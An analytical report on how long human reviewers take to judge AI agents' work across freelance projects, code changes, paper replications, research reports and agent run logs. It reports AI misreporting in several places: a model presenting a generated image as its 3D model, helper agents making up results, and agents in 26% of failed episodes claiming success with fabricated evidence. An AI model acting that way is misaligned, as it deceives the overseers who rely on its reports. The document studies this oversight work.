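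There is no public sign that either change has happened. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard page that lists Fable 5's score, describes the same three-point scale and three evaluators as the original paper and repeats the 94.4% figure. Neither this page nor the Center for AI Safety's announcement gives a time limit or an average review time for the newer agents, so the 20- and 30-minute limits may have changed, and the 0.7% ratio applies only to the 2025 agents.

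The organisers changed how the agents work. In 2025 each attempt had a budget of $30, and sessions in the team's own computer-use setup ended after an hour by default. The Center for AI Safety allowed the models it tested in 2026 up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent that opens the deliverable, criticises it as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. These changes may explain part of the rise in scores. The revisions should also fix many of the corrupt files and missing parts that once let evaluators reject a project in minutes.

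Some of the remaining faults are harder to find. Fable 5's engagement ring design looked much better than earlier attempts, but closer inspection showed crude prongs around the stone. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The model itself was untextured and malformed, which an evaluator who looked only at the picture could have missed.

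The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its evaluators with an AI judge that opens both deliverables in the relevant applications. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on four earlier agents, which had a combined pass rate of 3.3%, and then applied it to two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the agents in nearly the same order as the human evaluators, so it can help track progress. The Center continues to use people to decide whether a client would accept the work.

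## Code changes reviewed by maintainers and developers

Developers and agents submit code changes as pull requests, which are proposals that show the lines to be added and removed. Project logs mostly record elapsed time, so the evidence on how long people spend reviewing these changes is largely indirect. One study asked reviewers for the two times needed to calculate a review ratio, but its published write-up gives only their verdicts.

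### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026 METR published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 agent-written changes and 47 human ones. Two maintain scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one maintains Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one maintains pytest (a testing tool). The changes addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Five models wrote the agent changes, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the human changes were the ones the projects had originally merged. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change, and asked them to review on GitHub much as they normally would. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

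After each review, the maintainer recorded how long it had taken and estimated how long they would have needed to write a proper change from scratch. METR's write-up gives no results for either time, so readers can't calculate the ratio of review time to writing time. With those figures, they could calculate a ratio for each change and average the ratios. Because both times came from the same maintainer, the ratios would not be affected by the difference in familiarity between METR's contractors and its maintainers.

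Even with the figures, the task time would be an estimate, because the maintainers did not write the changes themselves. The review times might also be too low for a reviewer new to the issue. Each issue had about three agent-written changes, and a maintainer who had already judged one would understand the problem when reviewing the next. METR found no sign that this made maintainers harsher or more lenient, but it could easily have made them faster. GDPval avoided this problem by counting only each grader's first comparison on a task.

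The changes were also small. The human ones averaged about 17 lines, which a maintainer who knows the project could probably read in minutes. METR reduced the work further by deleting stray debugging files from the agents' changes and telling maintainers to ignore missing tests. But the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks and had to rely on being told that a change had passed the benchmark's tests.

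The verdicts at least show how short a review must be to save time. Maintainers were willing to merge only about a third to a half of the agent changes that passed the benchmark's tests. By the break-even calculation used for GDPval, delegating these fixes saves time only if a review takes less than that share of the time a person would need to write the fix, ignoring the agent's running time. METR treats an issue that annotators estimated at 15 minutes to an hour as a 30-minute task, so a maintainer would have to review the fix in less than 10 to 15 minutes to save time. The 3.5 minutes that METR's own maintainers averaged on internal issues would be well within that limit.

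This calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that a maintainer rewrites every rejected change. Many changes were rejected for poor code quality, such as verbose code or a failure to follow the project's conventions, and a few edits might have been enough to fix them. Other rejections were more serious, because the change did not fix the issue or broke other code even though it had passed the tests.

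The maintainers also rejected 32% of the human changes, all of which their projects had already merged. But they rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of these rejections were probably over details on which maintainers differ. After adjusting for this, METR concludes that maintainers would still reject roughly half of the agent changes that pass the tests.

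Agents appear much less capable when maintainers judge their work than when tests are used. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on 50-minute tasks when judged by tests, but only on 8-minute tasks when judged by maintainers. Both figures are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks fall in a narrow range of lengths. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually revise the change after hearing the maintainer's objections. Newer agents may do better, but a team relying on tests alone would have accepted many changes that these maintainers did not want.

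### How long agents' code takes to fix

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, estimates the time needed to fix an agent's code changes, not the time needed to review them. It covers 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Human maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and 4 hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet then attempted the same issues, and METR staff examined one attempt at each of 15 issues. They checked each attempt for five kinds of fault, found that none was mergeable as it stood, and estimated how long a person would need to make each one mergeable.

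| Agent changes | Number | Estimated fix time (minutes) | Share of the 78-minute average task time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examined | 15 | 42 | 54% |
| Passed the human author's tests | 4 | 26 | 33% |
| Failed the tests (derived from the other rows) | 11 | 48 | 61% |

METR describes the estimates as very rough and subjective. The staff who made them were not the projects' maintainers and based them on comparing the agent's code with the human solution. The 26-minute figure is based on only four changes, while the 78-minute figure is the average for all 18 issues. If the four issues where the agent passed were shorter than average, fixing its work would have taken more than a third of the task time.

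If these estimates cover only the repairs, review time must be added to them. A person who spends 42 minutes fixing an average change saves time only if reviewing it takes less than 36 minutes, or 46% of the task time. For changes that pass the tests, the limit is 52 minutes, or 67%. These limits are fairly generous, but they would be lower if they included the time spent writing the request and preparing the agent's working environment.

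Fix time is a poor substitute for review time because some faults are much quicker to find than to fix, while a subtle bug can take a long time to find and need only a one-line correction. All four changes that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or similar problems. A reviewer can see within seconds that a change has no tests, but writing them takes far longer. The quickest of the four changes to fix would have taken an estimated 15 minutes.

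The issues came from a larger METR trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 issues, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. The developers took about 19% longer when they could use AI. In his re-analysis of the trial's public data, Lijo also compares the time spent correcting each change after another person had reviewed it. For the 230 issues where this time was recorded, it averaged 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 without. The 5.2-minute difference could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 0.6 minutes less with AI to 12.1 minutes more.

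Before the trial assigned each issue, the developers forecast how long it would take. The forecasts averaged 116 minutes for issues where AI was later allowed and 106 for the others, so the corrections took about 13% and 9% of the forecast time. The correction time covers only repairs made after the developer submitted the change, so neither percentage compares review time with work time. Any time the developers spent reading and checking the AI's suggestions came earlier, as part of the work itself.

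### Why elapsed time and comments do not measure effort

He et al. followed a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double the number of changes they merged. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Total changes tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

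The time elapsed after the first human review was about 20% longer for changes the company labelled as AI-written than for other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size. This is the study's closest measure to hours of active review, which it does not report. AI-written changes also received about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision, and He and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers engaged with them more. That may be right, but reviewers with twice as many changes to handle might also take longer to return to each one.

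Other figures from the company suggest that people read less carefully as the volume grew. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. AI reviewers took over much of the checking, and the share of changes they covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

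The company's elapsed times fell in early 2026 largely because fewer changes went through careful human review, so the drop does not show that reviewers became faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received a human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

In open-source projects, the time between submission and merging can also be too short to include a review. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found that 28.3% of 33,707 agent changes merged within a minute of submission. The median change in this group altered 68 lines, so a reviewer would have to read more than 4,000 lines an hour to finish in that time. Some developers may have read the code in the agent's own interface before submitting it. About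 98% of these merges came from OpenAI's Codex, which suggests that they depend more on how people use that product than on how quickly people review code.

*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) measures review efficiency by how long a change takes to reach completion. By that measure, a change that merges instantly looks efficient even if no one has read it.

Counting comments avoids the problem of waiting time, but the count cannot be converted into minutes, because a comment might take ten seconds or follow an hour of testing. Dao and colleagues define effort as the number of reviews and comments on a change, including those by bots. They identify almost the same high-effort changes when they leave the bots out, so the count may be useful for deciding which changes need attention first.

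Much of the activity on a change is not human review. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* began with 94,865 reviews and comments on agent changes, and had 31% left after removing 52,123 by bots and 13,781 that were empty. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) classified 26% of the human comments on agent changes as instructions to the agent, compared with 2% of the comments on human changes, in projects that had both. The remaining human comments, which it groups in one category, include criticism of the code but also "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

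The number of comments can also understate reviewers' effort. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight review activities by how much time each took, with 1 taking the most. Writing feedback had an average rank of 5.25 for human changes and 6.06 for AI-written ones. If reviewers of AI-written code spend a smaller share of their time writing, they could leave fewer comments without reading any less. The rankings do not show whether total review time went up or down.

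Studies also disagree on how many rounds of review AI-written code needs. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference once it compared changes by the same author. The number of rounds also doesn't show how long review takes, since a second round may involve rereading everything or glancing at one corrected line.

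### How many changes get no human review

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent changes on GitHub. Automated reviewers alone examined another 23%, so people took part in reviewing about 16%. Averaging human review time over all changes therefore badly understates how long it takes to judge one piece of work. If a human review takes 10 minutes, for example, the average is 1.6 minutes per change. That average may still help a company budget its reviewers' time.

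The 61% seems to depend heavily on which projects use agents. In projects with both agent and human changes, 29% of agent changes had no review, compared with 35% of human ones. People took part in reviewing 30% of the agent changes and 31% of the human ones. People who use agents may be more common in projects where nobody else is available to review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines the open-source AI research code of 224 organisations, where review is more common. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for most of it.

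In the sample behind *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, more than half of the merged agent-written changes had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written changes, about 14%. At the company that He and colleagues studied, though, human review became less common over a similar period.

| Changes | Without human review | Comparison |
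|---|---|---|
| Agent changes on GitHub (Duma and colleagues) | 84% | None for all projects |
| Agent changes in projects with both kinds (Duma and colleagues) | 70% | 69% of human changes |
| Merged agent changes, mid-2025 (*3100 Opinions*) | Over 50% | About 14% of human changes |
| Merged agent changes, early 2026 (*3100 Opinions*) | Falling towards 14% | About 14% of human changes |
| All changes at one company, end of study (He and colleagues) | 32% | 11% at the start |

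Part of the variation comes from differences in who counts as a reviewer. When a developer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, the log records a human reviewing someone else's work, but the developer could equally be seen as an author approving their own. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that 40.1% of agent changes had no reviewer except the developer who invoked the agent. Agent changes receive more independent review than human changes if these developers count as reviewers, and less if they count as authors.

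The developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer for the review ratio, because they are qualified and are judging the agent's work. But their reading may not appear in the log. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of a project's code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than its core members did.

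Lighter review has not led to an obvious increase in bugs. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that reversed earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent changes with as many human ones and found that the agents' changes were no more likely to introduce bugs. But developers may give agents the safer tasks, and these measures can miss faults that take months to appear or code that is hard to maintain.

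### Large changes

Reading speed is another way to estimate review time when nobody has timed the review. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 lines an hour when reading closely and 500 when reading quickly. These speeds are illustrative, not measured.

| Code | Lines | At 200 lines an hour | At 500 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human change in METR's March 2026 study | 17 | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
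| Average human change in METR's August 2025 study | Over 500 | Over 2.5 hours | Over 1 hour |
| One developer's monthly output at the company studied by He and colleagues, April 2026 | 12,505 | 63 hours | 25 hours |
| Port of Bun, July 2026 | 535,496 | 2,677 hours | 1,071 hours |

For the August 2025 issues, the review ratio could exceed 100%. Maintainers took 1.3 hours on average to resolve them, with changes that averaged over 500 lines. Reading 500 lines at 200 an hour would take 2.5 hours, or 192% of the task time. A reviewer would have to read at least 385 lines an hour to take less time than the author did. Maintainers probably read much faster than that, since a large library contains many tests and documentation files that follow a familiar pattern. The comparison uses the length of the human changes, and an agent's solution to the same issue may be longer or shorter.

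The time a change takes to review depends on more than its length. The 239 practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said that their effort also depended on whether an AI-written change had a limited scope, a clear reason and evidence that it worked beyond passing the automated tests. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code after it merged. Without these, the reviewer has to work out what the change is for before judging whether it is good.

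At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average active developer changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. If developers shared the reviewing equally and checked every line at 200 lines an hour, each would have spent 26 hours a month on it in early 2025 and 63 hours in April 2026. Developers were active on about 15 days that April, or roughly 122 hours at 8 hours a day, so reviewing would have taken about half of their time. Some of the lines were generated automatically and needed little attention, but the amount of reading probably helps explain why so many approvals came without a comment.

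In an extreme case, Jarred Sumner's July 2026 port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, came to 535,496 lines in 11 days. One person reading 200 lines an hour for 40 hours a week would need about 67 weeks to read it. Keeping pace with the port would take about 30 people reading at that speed for 8 hours a day, or about 12 people at 500 lines an hour. These figures cover a single reading and leave no time to discuss problems or check corrections.

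A port is easier to check by testing than most changes of its size, because the original program shows what the new one should do. Developers can run the same tests on both versions and spend their time on the differences in the results. These tests don't show whether the new code is readable or easy to maintain. Problems with both were among the reasons METR's maintainers gave for rejecting changes that had passed their tests.

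## Replicated papers and research reports

Reviewing research can take far longer than reviewing a typical code change. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt to replicate a machine-learning paper. In a study of AI-written research reports, experts took about 16 minutes to read and rank each one. Much of the difference comes from how much of the work the reviewers had to check.

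### Grading a rebuilt paper

PaperBench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but it is not allowed to see their code. It has to write its own, along with a script that runs the experiments. Starace and colleagues then run the script on a fresh machine, so graders can see what the code produces without rerunning it themselves.

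Each paper has a rubric that one of its authors helped write. The rubric starts with a broad requirement, such as reproducing the paper's main contributions, and divides it into smaller ones until a grader can mark each as a pass or a fail. The final score is a weighted average of these marks. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 criteria of three types.

| Type of criterion | What the grader checks | Number | Share |
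|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code appears to implement a method correctly | 3,674 | 44% |
| Execution | Running the script carried out a particular step | 4,076 | 49% |
| Result match | The output agrees with a particular result in the paper | 566 | 7% |

The number of criteria largely explains the grading time. Starace and colleagues kept dividing requirements until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The average rubric has 416 criteria, which would take 104 hours at 15 minutes each. The shortest rubric, with 69 criteria, would take 17 hours, and the longest, with 1,963, would take 491.

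Actual grading was faster than this. It took "on the order of tens of hours per paper" in preliminary experiments, but Starace and colleagues assume 12 hours in a chart comparing the cost of human and automatic grading, and they do not explain the difference. For 416 criteria, 12 hours works out to 1.7 minutes each, and 20 hours to 2.9 minutes.

Graders can average a few minutes per criterion because one finding often lets them score many criteria at once. If an attempt has no working script, it fails every execution and result criterion, which together make up 56% of the total. In the longest rubric, 1,815 of the 1,963 criteria are about whether a particular experimental step ran, and a grader may be able to score hundreds of them from a single log file.

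Even so, a PaperBench grader has to keep going after finding a fatal flaw, because an attempt that fails to reproduce the main result still earns credit for the parts that work. Evaluators giving a holistic verdict in the Remote Labor Index could stop at the first such flaw. The best agent in the main 2025 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored only 21.0%, and more complete attempts would probably take longer to grade, as with freelance projects.

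Experts would presumably save time with a rubric that had fewer, broader criteria, although each judgment would be harder. Starace and colleagues tested this idea with an automatic judge. They merged the criteria below the third level of one rubric and had the judge give each merged group a score between 0 and 1. Grading was about ten times cheaper and only slightly less accurate on that attempt, but they saw unsatisfactory results in other cases.

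### How grading compares with doing the work

To see how well people do at the same task, Starace and colleagues recruited eight researchers who had or were pursuing a doctorate in machine learning, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. The researchers worked part-time and recorded their hours on timesheets. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers where that attempt reached 48 hours, the average score was 41.4%.

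In 48 hours, the researchers completed 41.4% of the work, as the rubric weights it. At that rate, a perfect replication would take 48 ÷ 0.414, or about 116 hours. This is only an illustration, and it may be too low because the researchers still had the hardest part to do. They had earned 72.4% of the credit for code but only 8.9% of the credit for matching results.

| Review time | 48 hours, from timesheets, for a 41.4% score | 116 hours, extrapolated to a perfect score |
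|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, assumed in the cost comparison | 25% | 10% |
| 20 hours, a low reading of "tens of hours" | 42% | 17% |
| 50 hours, a high reading of "tens of hours" | 104% | 43% |

The 48-hour column compares grading time with the work people had done, while the 116-hour column is closer to a true review ratio. The ratio could plausibly exceed 100% only if grading took around 50 hours and a partial replication is the right comparison.

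The human times also include hours when a machine was running experiments unattended, which overstates the researchers' own labour. The researchers could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, so they might have needed longer without help. The preliminary grading experiments may not have covered the same papers as the human attempts. If the graded papers had longer rubrics than the ones the researchers tried to replicate, the ratio of grading time to replication time is too high.

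These review times exclude writing the rubric, which took many tens of hours per paper. A team that grades only one or two attempts could spend more time writing the rubric than using it. Starace and colleagues ran 646 attempts, an average of 32 per paper, so each attempt accounted for only a small share of the time spent writing a rubric.

### Human grades as a test for automatic judges

Grading all 646 attempts by hand at 12 hours each would take 7,752 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. Starace and colleagues therefore used an AI model as the judge and tested it on a smaller set of human-graded work called JudgeEval.

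The researchers took partial replications of five papers, four from the benchmark and one from a separate development set. They had written some replications from scratch and made others by modifying the original authors' code. They then graded every criterion pass or fail by hand and treated those grades as the correct answers.

The chosen judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, cost about $66 per paper and achieved an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1 and falls with both wrong passes and wrong failures. The judge scored highest on whether results matched (0.94) and lowest on whether the code was correct (0.72). Comparing numbers in a log with those in a paper is fairly mechanical, while judging code requires understanding the method, so human graders may also spend much of their time on the code.

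JudgeEval treats the human grades as perfect. It cannot show how often a second expert would have marked a criterion differently, or whether a grader's accuracy falls after several hours of checking. If the human grades contain mistakes, some of the judge's apparent errors may be correct.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) compares how an automatic judge and human participants ranked replication attempts. The judge used a separate rubric for each task and ranked attempts more consistently than the participants did. Consistency is useful for training agents, but a consistent judge can still repeat the same mistake. On several tasks, the judge's rankings differed from the human ones.

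In other replication studies, people have less to check. In *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which covers research on language models, experts took about ten minutes to evaluate a piece of code and write a brief justification. Experts also spent roughly five hours per paper preparing and checking the benchmark's annotations, but that is not a measure of how long the task takes. For the main score in *ReplicationBench* (2025), which uses astrophysics papers, software checks whether each numerical answer is as close as the paper's original authors require. Because a correct number does not show how the agent obtained it, authors and other experts also read some trajectories to look for guessing and shortcuts.

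### Original authors judging an agent's research

Unlike replication, new research has no known target. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for AI model use and a further budget for computing. Authors from the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

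Both authors rejected the agents' papers. The paper on controlling the personality traits of language models received 2 out of 6, and the one on detecting when a model for tabular data has become unreliable received 1. Both authors were confident in their verdicts, but they knew that an agent had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which could have made them harsher.

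Kirgis and colleagues did not publish the reviewers' hours, saying only that in-depth grading means spending "days on the review" and that the original authors had spent months on the questions. If the review took two working days and the research took three months, the ratio would be about 3%. With five days of review and one month of research, it would be about 24%. The shorter research time may be fairer, because each agent tackled only one question from a longer paper. If several people worked on the original research, the total labour would be greater and the ratio lower.

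According to the published reviews, the reviewers found the faults by reading the papers closely and comparing them with earlier research. Neither review mentions rerunning an experiment or opening the agent's code. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tabular data, noticed that the main text and an appendix described two different detection methods. He recognised one as an existing technique and the other as part of an existing technique. He also objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found that they failed and concluded that no such signal could work.

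David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personality traits, found similar problems in its design. The agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. It had also trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured success partly by counting words typical of that trait, so the measure could be circular. He pointed out a missing control experiment and complained that dense writing hid what the agent had done.

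Someone who had spent months on the same question could see these faults by reading the text. Nguyen already knew from experience that the agent's signals did not work. The authors' own research served much the same purpose as a reference deliverable.

Accepting a paper would also have taken more work than rejecting it, because a reviewer who found the design sound would still need to check whether the results were real. Nguyen asked for a comparison between the agent's version of an existing method and the original public code. In peer review, researchers who submit a paper run such checks themselves. A manager who plans to rely on an agent's findings would have to run them or send the paper back to the agent.

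Kirgis's team separately checked the honesty of the results by reading the agents' raw exchanges with the AI model and all the code the agents had saved. They found no sign that the final papers hid or misrepresented experiments. They found five cases in which helper agents had made up or misreported results, but the main agent caught all five before the final draft. A reviewer with only the finished paper could not have seen any of this. At least seven people helped analyse the logs, partly with AI tools, and the authors' review times would not include that work.

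The team had also made the papers easier to review. When they found drafts inscrutable, they asked the agents to rewrite them more clearly. They had earlier discarded two trial papers as too weak to be worth the authors' time. A company that asked its researchers to review whatever an agent produced would have to do this filtering too.

AI reviewers might reduce the work of reviewing. They raised many of the same objections as the authors, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But both papers were bad, so a tool that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge.

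*Into the Unknown* (2026) gives each scientist three anonymous follow-up papers, each by a different agent. The scientist answers three questions about each paper, including whether it comes near the quality of their own work. These questions suit an overall judgment, but they would not replace the line-by-line checks needed before building on a result.

### Reading a report and checking its claims

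Deep research systems are agents that search for sources and write long reports with citations. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) gives two average times that experts took to judge such reports on computer science questions. Four of the experts had doctorates and one had a master's degree, and they earned an average of $31 an hour.

In the simpler task, an expert took 45–50 minutes, or 15–17 minutes per report, to read three reports on the same question and rank them by overall quality. In the longer task, the expert also marked irrelevant passages, rated how fully each report covered the question and checked five to eight central claims per report against their citations. This took 90 minutes, or 30 minutes per report. Hwang and colleagues describe both figures as average completion times but do not explain how they recorded them.

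The extra work added 13–15 minutes per report. If the experts had spent all of that time on claims, each claim would have taken between 1.7 and 3 minutes. The actual time per claim was probably shorter, since they had other ratings to make. Experts also ranked reports on randomly assigned questions, but for the longer task they chose or wrote questions close to their own research, which may have changed how quickly they read.

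These checks were relatively easy because the experts used the evidence provided with the report. They did not have to find the relevant passage in a long paper or decide whether an excerpt misrepresented the whole paper. Someone who starts with only a title and a link will usually need longer.

The following table is an illustration based on assumed figures. It assumes that a researcher would need 16 hours to write a report with 60 cited claims. It also assumes that reading the report takes 16 minutes, checking a claim against an excerpt takes 2 minutes, and finding and reading the passage in the original source takes 10 minutes.

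| What the reviewer does | Calculation (minutes) | Review time | Review ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the report | 16 | 16 minutes | 2% |
| Also checks 8 claims against excerpts | 16 + 8 × 2 | 32 minutes | 3% |
| Checks all 60 claims against excerpts | 16 + 60 × 2 | 2 hours 16 minutes | 14% |
| Checks all 60 claims in the original sources | 16 + 60 × 10 | 10 hours 16 minutes | 64% |

The same report can therefore have a ratio of 2% or 64%, depending on what the reviewer wants to know. Reading may be enough to tell whether a report is clear and covers the question, but a reader who doesn't know the subject won't spot a plausible false claim by reading alone.

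Checking a sample saves time but can miss errors. If 6 of the 60 claims were unsupported, a random sample of 8 would miss all 6 about 41% of the time. The experts in Hwang's study chose central claims instead of random ones. This makes sense if errors in those claims would do the most damage, but it gives a poorer estimate of how many errors the whole report contains.

Hwang and colleagues do not report how long a person would take to write the reports, so a review ratio cannot be calculated from their review times. At GDPval's ratio of 27%, a 30-minute review would correspond to less than two hours of writing. A researcher would probably need longer than that to find and read the sources and write the report, so the ratio for these partial checks is likely below 27%.

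Despite their qualifications, the experts also often disagreed. When two of them compared the same pair of reports, they gave the same answer only 55% of the time, although in many of the disagreements only one of them called a tie. Some experts cared most about whether citations supported the claims, while others gave more weight to coverage and relevance, and extra reading time would not remove these differences.

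Automatic checking could reduce the time spent on claims, but the results in this study were mixed. Fifteen researchers judged whether citations supported 80 claims, and an AI judge agreed with them 69% of the time. In 85% of the disagreements, or about a quarter of all claims, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher did not consider fully supported. Agreement rose to 75% without the claims from one system that were confusing. A reviewer could use such a judge to find claims that need attention, but could not safely ignore the ones it approved.

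Other evaluations describe the review work but do not report how long it took. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), three annotators with doctoral-level expertise rated each of 72 reports for breadth, depth and overall quality. In *ReportLogic* (2026), annotators compared two reports on several aspects of their reasoning and earned about $28 per comparison. At the $31 an hour that Hwang's experts earned, this would pay for 54 minutes, or 27 minutes per report. The actual time may have been different, because the fee was flat and the two groups may have earned different hourly rates.

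### What peer review takes

Reviewers of human research also spend far less time on a paper than the researchers did. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal to reform conference reviewing, assumes in its model that each full review takes 2 hours and each paper gets three reviews. If one person worked on a paper full-time for three months, or about 500 hours, a single review would take 0.4% as long as the research, and all three together 1.2%. These percentages would be lower for the many papers with several authors.

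The ratio is this low partly because reviewers do not verify everything. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the NeurIPS machine-learning conference tells reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but does not expect them to check every line. Their verdicts are correspondingly unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If the conference had repeated the process, it would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted.

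At two hours per review, three reviews for each of the 30,709 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026 would take about 184,000 hours, or 92 years of full-time work. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports a survey-based estimate of 25 to 32 reviews per person each year. At two hours each, those reviews would take a typical respondent 50 to 64 hours a year, but the time per review may be quite different in that field.

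As with code changes, the wait for a decision is much longer than the review itself. *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026) describes a process at the ICLR conference that takes three to four months.

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* suggests spending less time on weaker papers. After an initial check that 80% of submissions pass, reviewers would give each remaining paper twenty quick assessments of 6 minutes. Only 30% of all submissions would then receive three full reviews:

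0.8 × 20 × 0.1 hours + 0.3 × 3 × 2 hours = 3.4 hours per submission

This is 2.6 hours less than under the current system, but the saving would fall to 1 hour if each quick assessment took as long as 12 minutes.

Agent-written papers could add to this workload because they are cheap to produce. At current levels of review, ten submissions would take reviewers 60 hours, even if they rejected them all. Kirgis and colleagues also warn that a developer could submit many such papers and announce only the acceptances. Readers would then not know about the rejected papers or the hours reviewers spent on them.

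## Full records of agent runs

Reviewers who read a trajectory usually want to find out where the run went wrong, not whether its deliverable is acceptable. In the studies that report times, one reading takes about half an hour. Further checks can bring the total to two person-hours per trajectory, which can be longer than a person would need to do the task.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

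*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed 223-step run in which a team of agents had to plan a three-day trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale on a budget of $1,200. At step 73, the accommodation agent began recording nightly prices as if they covered both nights. The team later chose a rental at $317 a night, so the two nights cost $634. With $596 for flights, the trip came to $1,230 before food. One agent approved the budget, and another corrected a separate arithmetic mistake but left the accommodation price unchanged.

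To trace the failure to step 73, a reviewer has to work back from the final itinerary, rule out the later steps that only repeated the mistake, and confirm that no agent repaired it. The reviewer also has to know that prices in this benchmark are per night, because the search results in the trajectory didn't include that information.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a formal definition of the step that reviewers look for. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if the trajectory *τ* ends in failure and 0 if it ends in success. Replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, adjust the later steps to follow from it, and call the result *τ*<sub>*t*</sub>. Step *t* is a decisive error if

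*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*<sub>*t*</sub>) = 0

Reviewers report the earliest decisive error, which agent made it and why it was an error. They work from the log of a finished episode, so they have to judge what would have happened if the error had been corrected.

Reviewers can't stop at the first mistake, because agents often recover. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 71% of successful episodes by command-line coding agents contained at least one error. In failed episodes, the median decisive error came at step 7, while the median episode ran to 27 steps. A reviewer who suspects an error at step 7 still has to read the remaining steps to check whether the agent corrected it.

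The agent's own account of the result is a poor substitute for reading the record. In 26% of the failed episodes, the agent claimed success and fabricated evidence for it.

### Reported reading times

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) presents 148 labelled records of agent runs from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require web searches and other tools, and the coding benchmark SWE-bench. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging went through each record in order. They marked every error and noted its category, evidence and impact. They also scored each run as a whole for reliability, security, planning and how well the agent followed instructions.

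This took an average of 30 minutes for a GAIA trajectory and 40 minutes for a SWE-bench one. Machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds. The paper says that verification added 20 minutes but gives totals of about 110 and 120 minutes, so the 20 minutes must refer to each round:

30 + 4 × 20 = 110 person-minutes for GAIA

40 + 4 × 20 = 120 person-minutes for SWE-bench

The paper does not explain how the team recorded these times. It also gives checking results for only 63 of the 148 trajectories, so the totals may not apply to the full set. The annotators did not verify anything outside the trajectory, such as whether a web page contained what the agent reported, and Deshpande and colleagues note that doing so would have taken longer.

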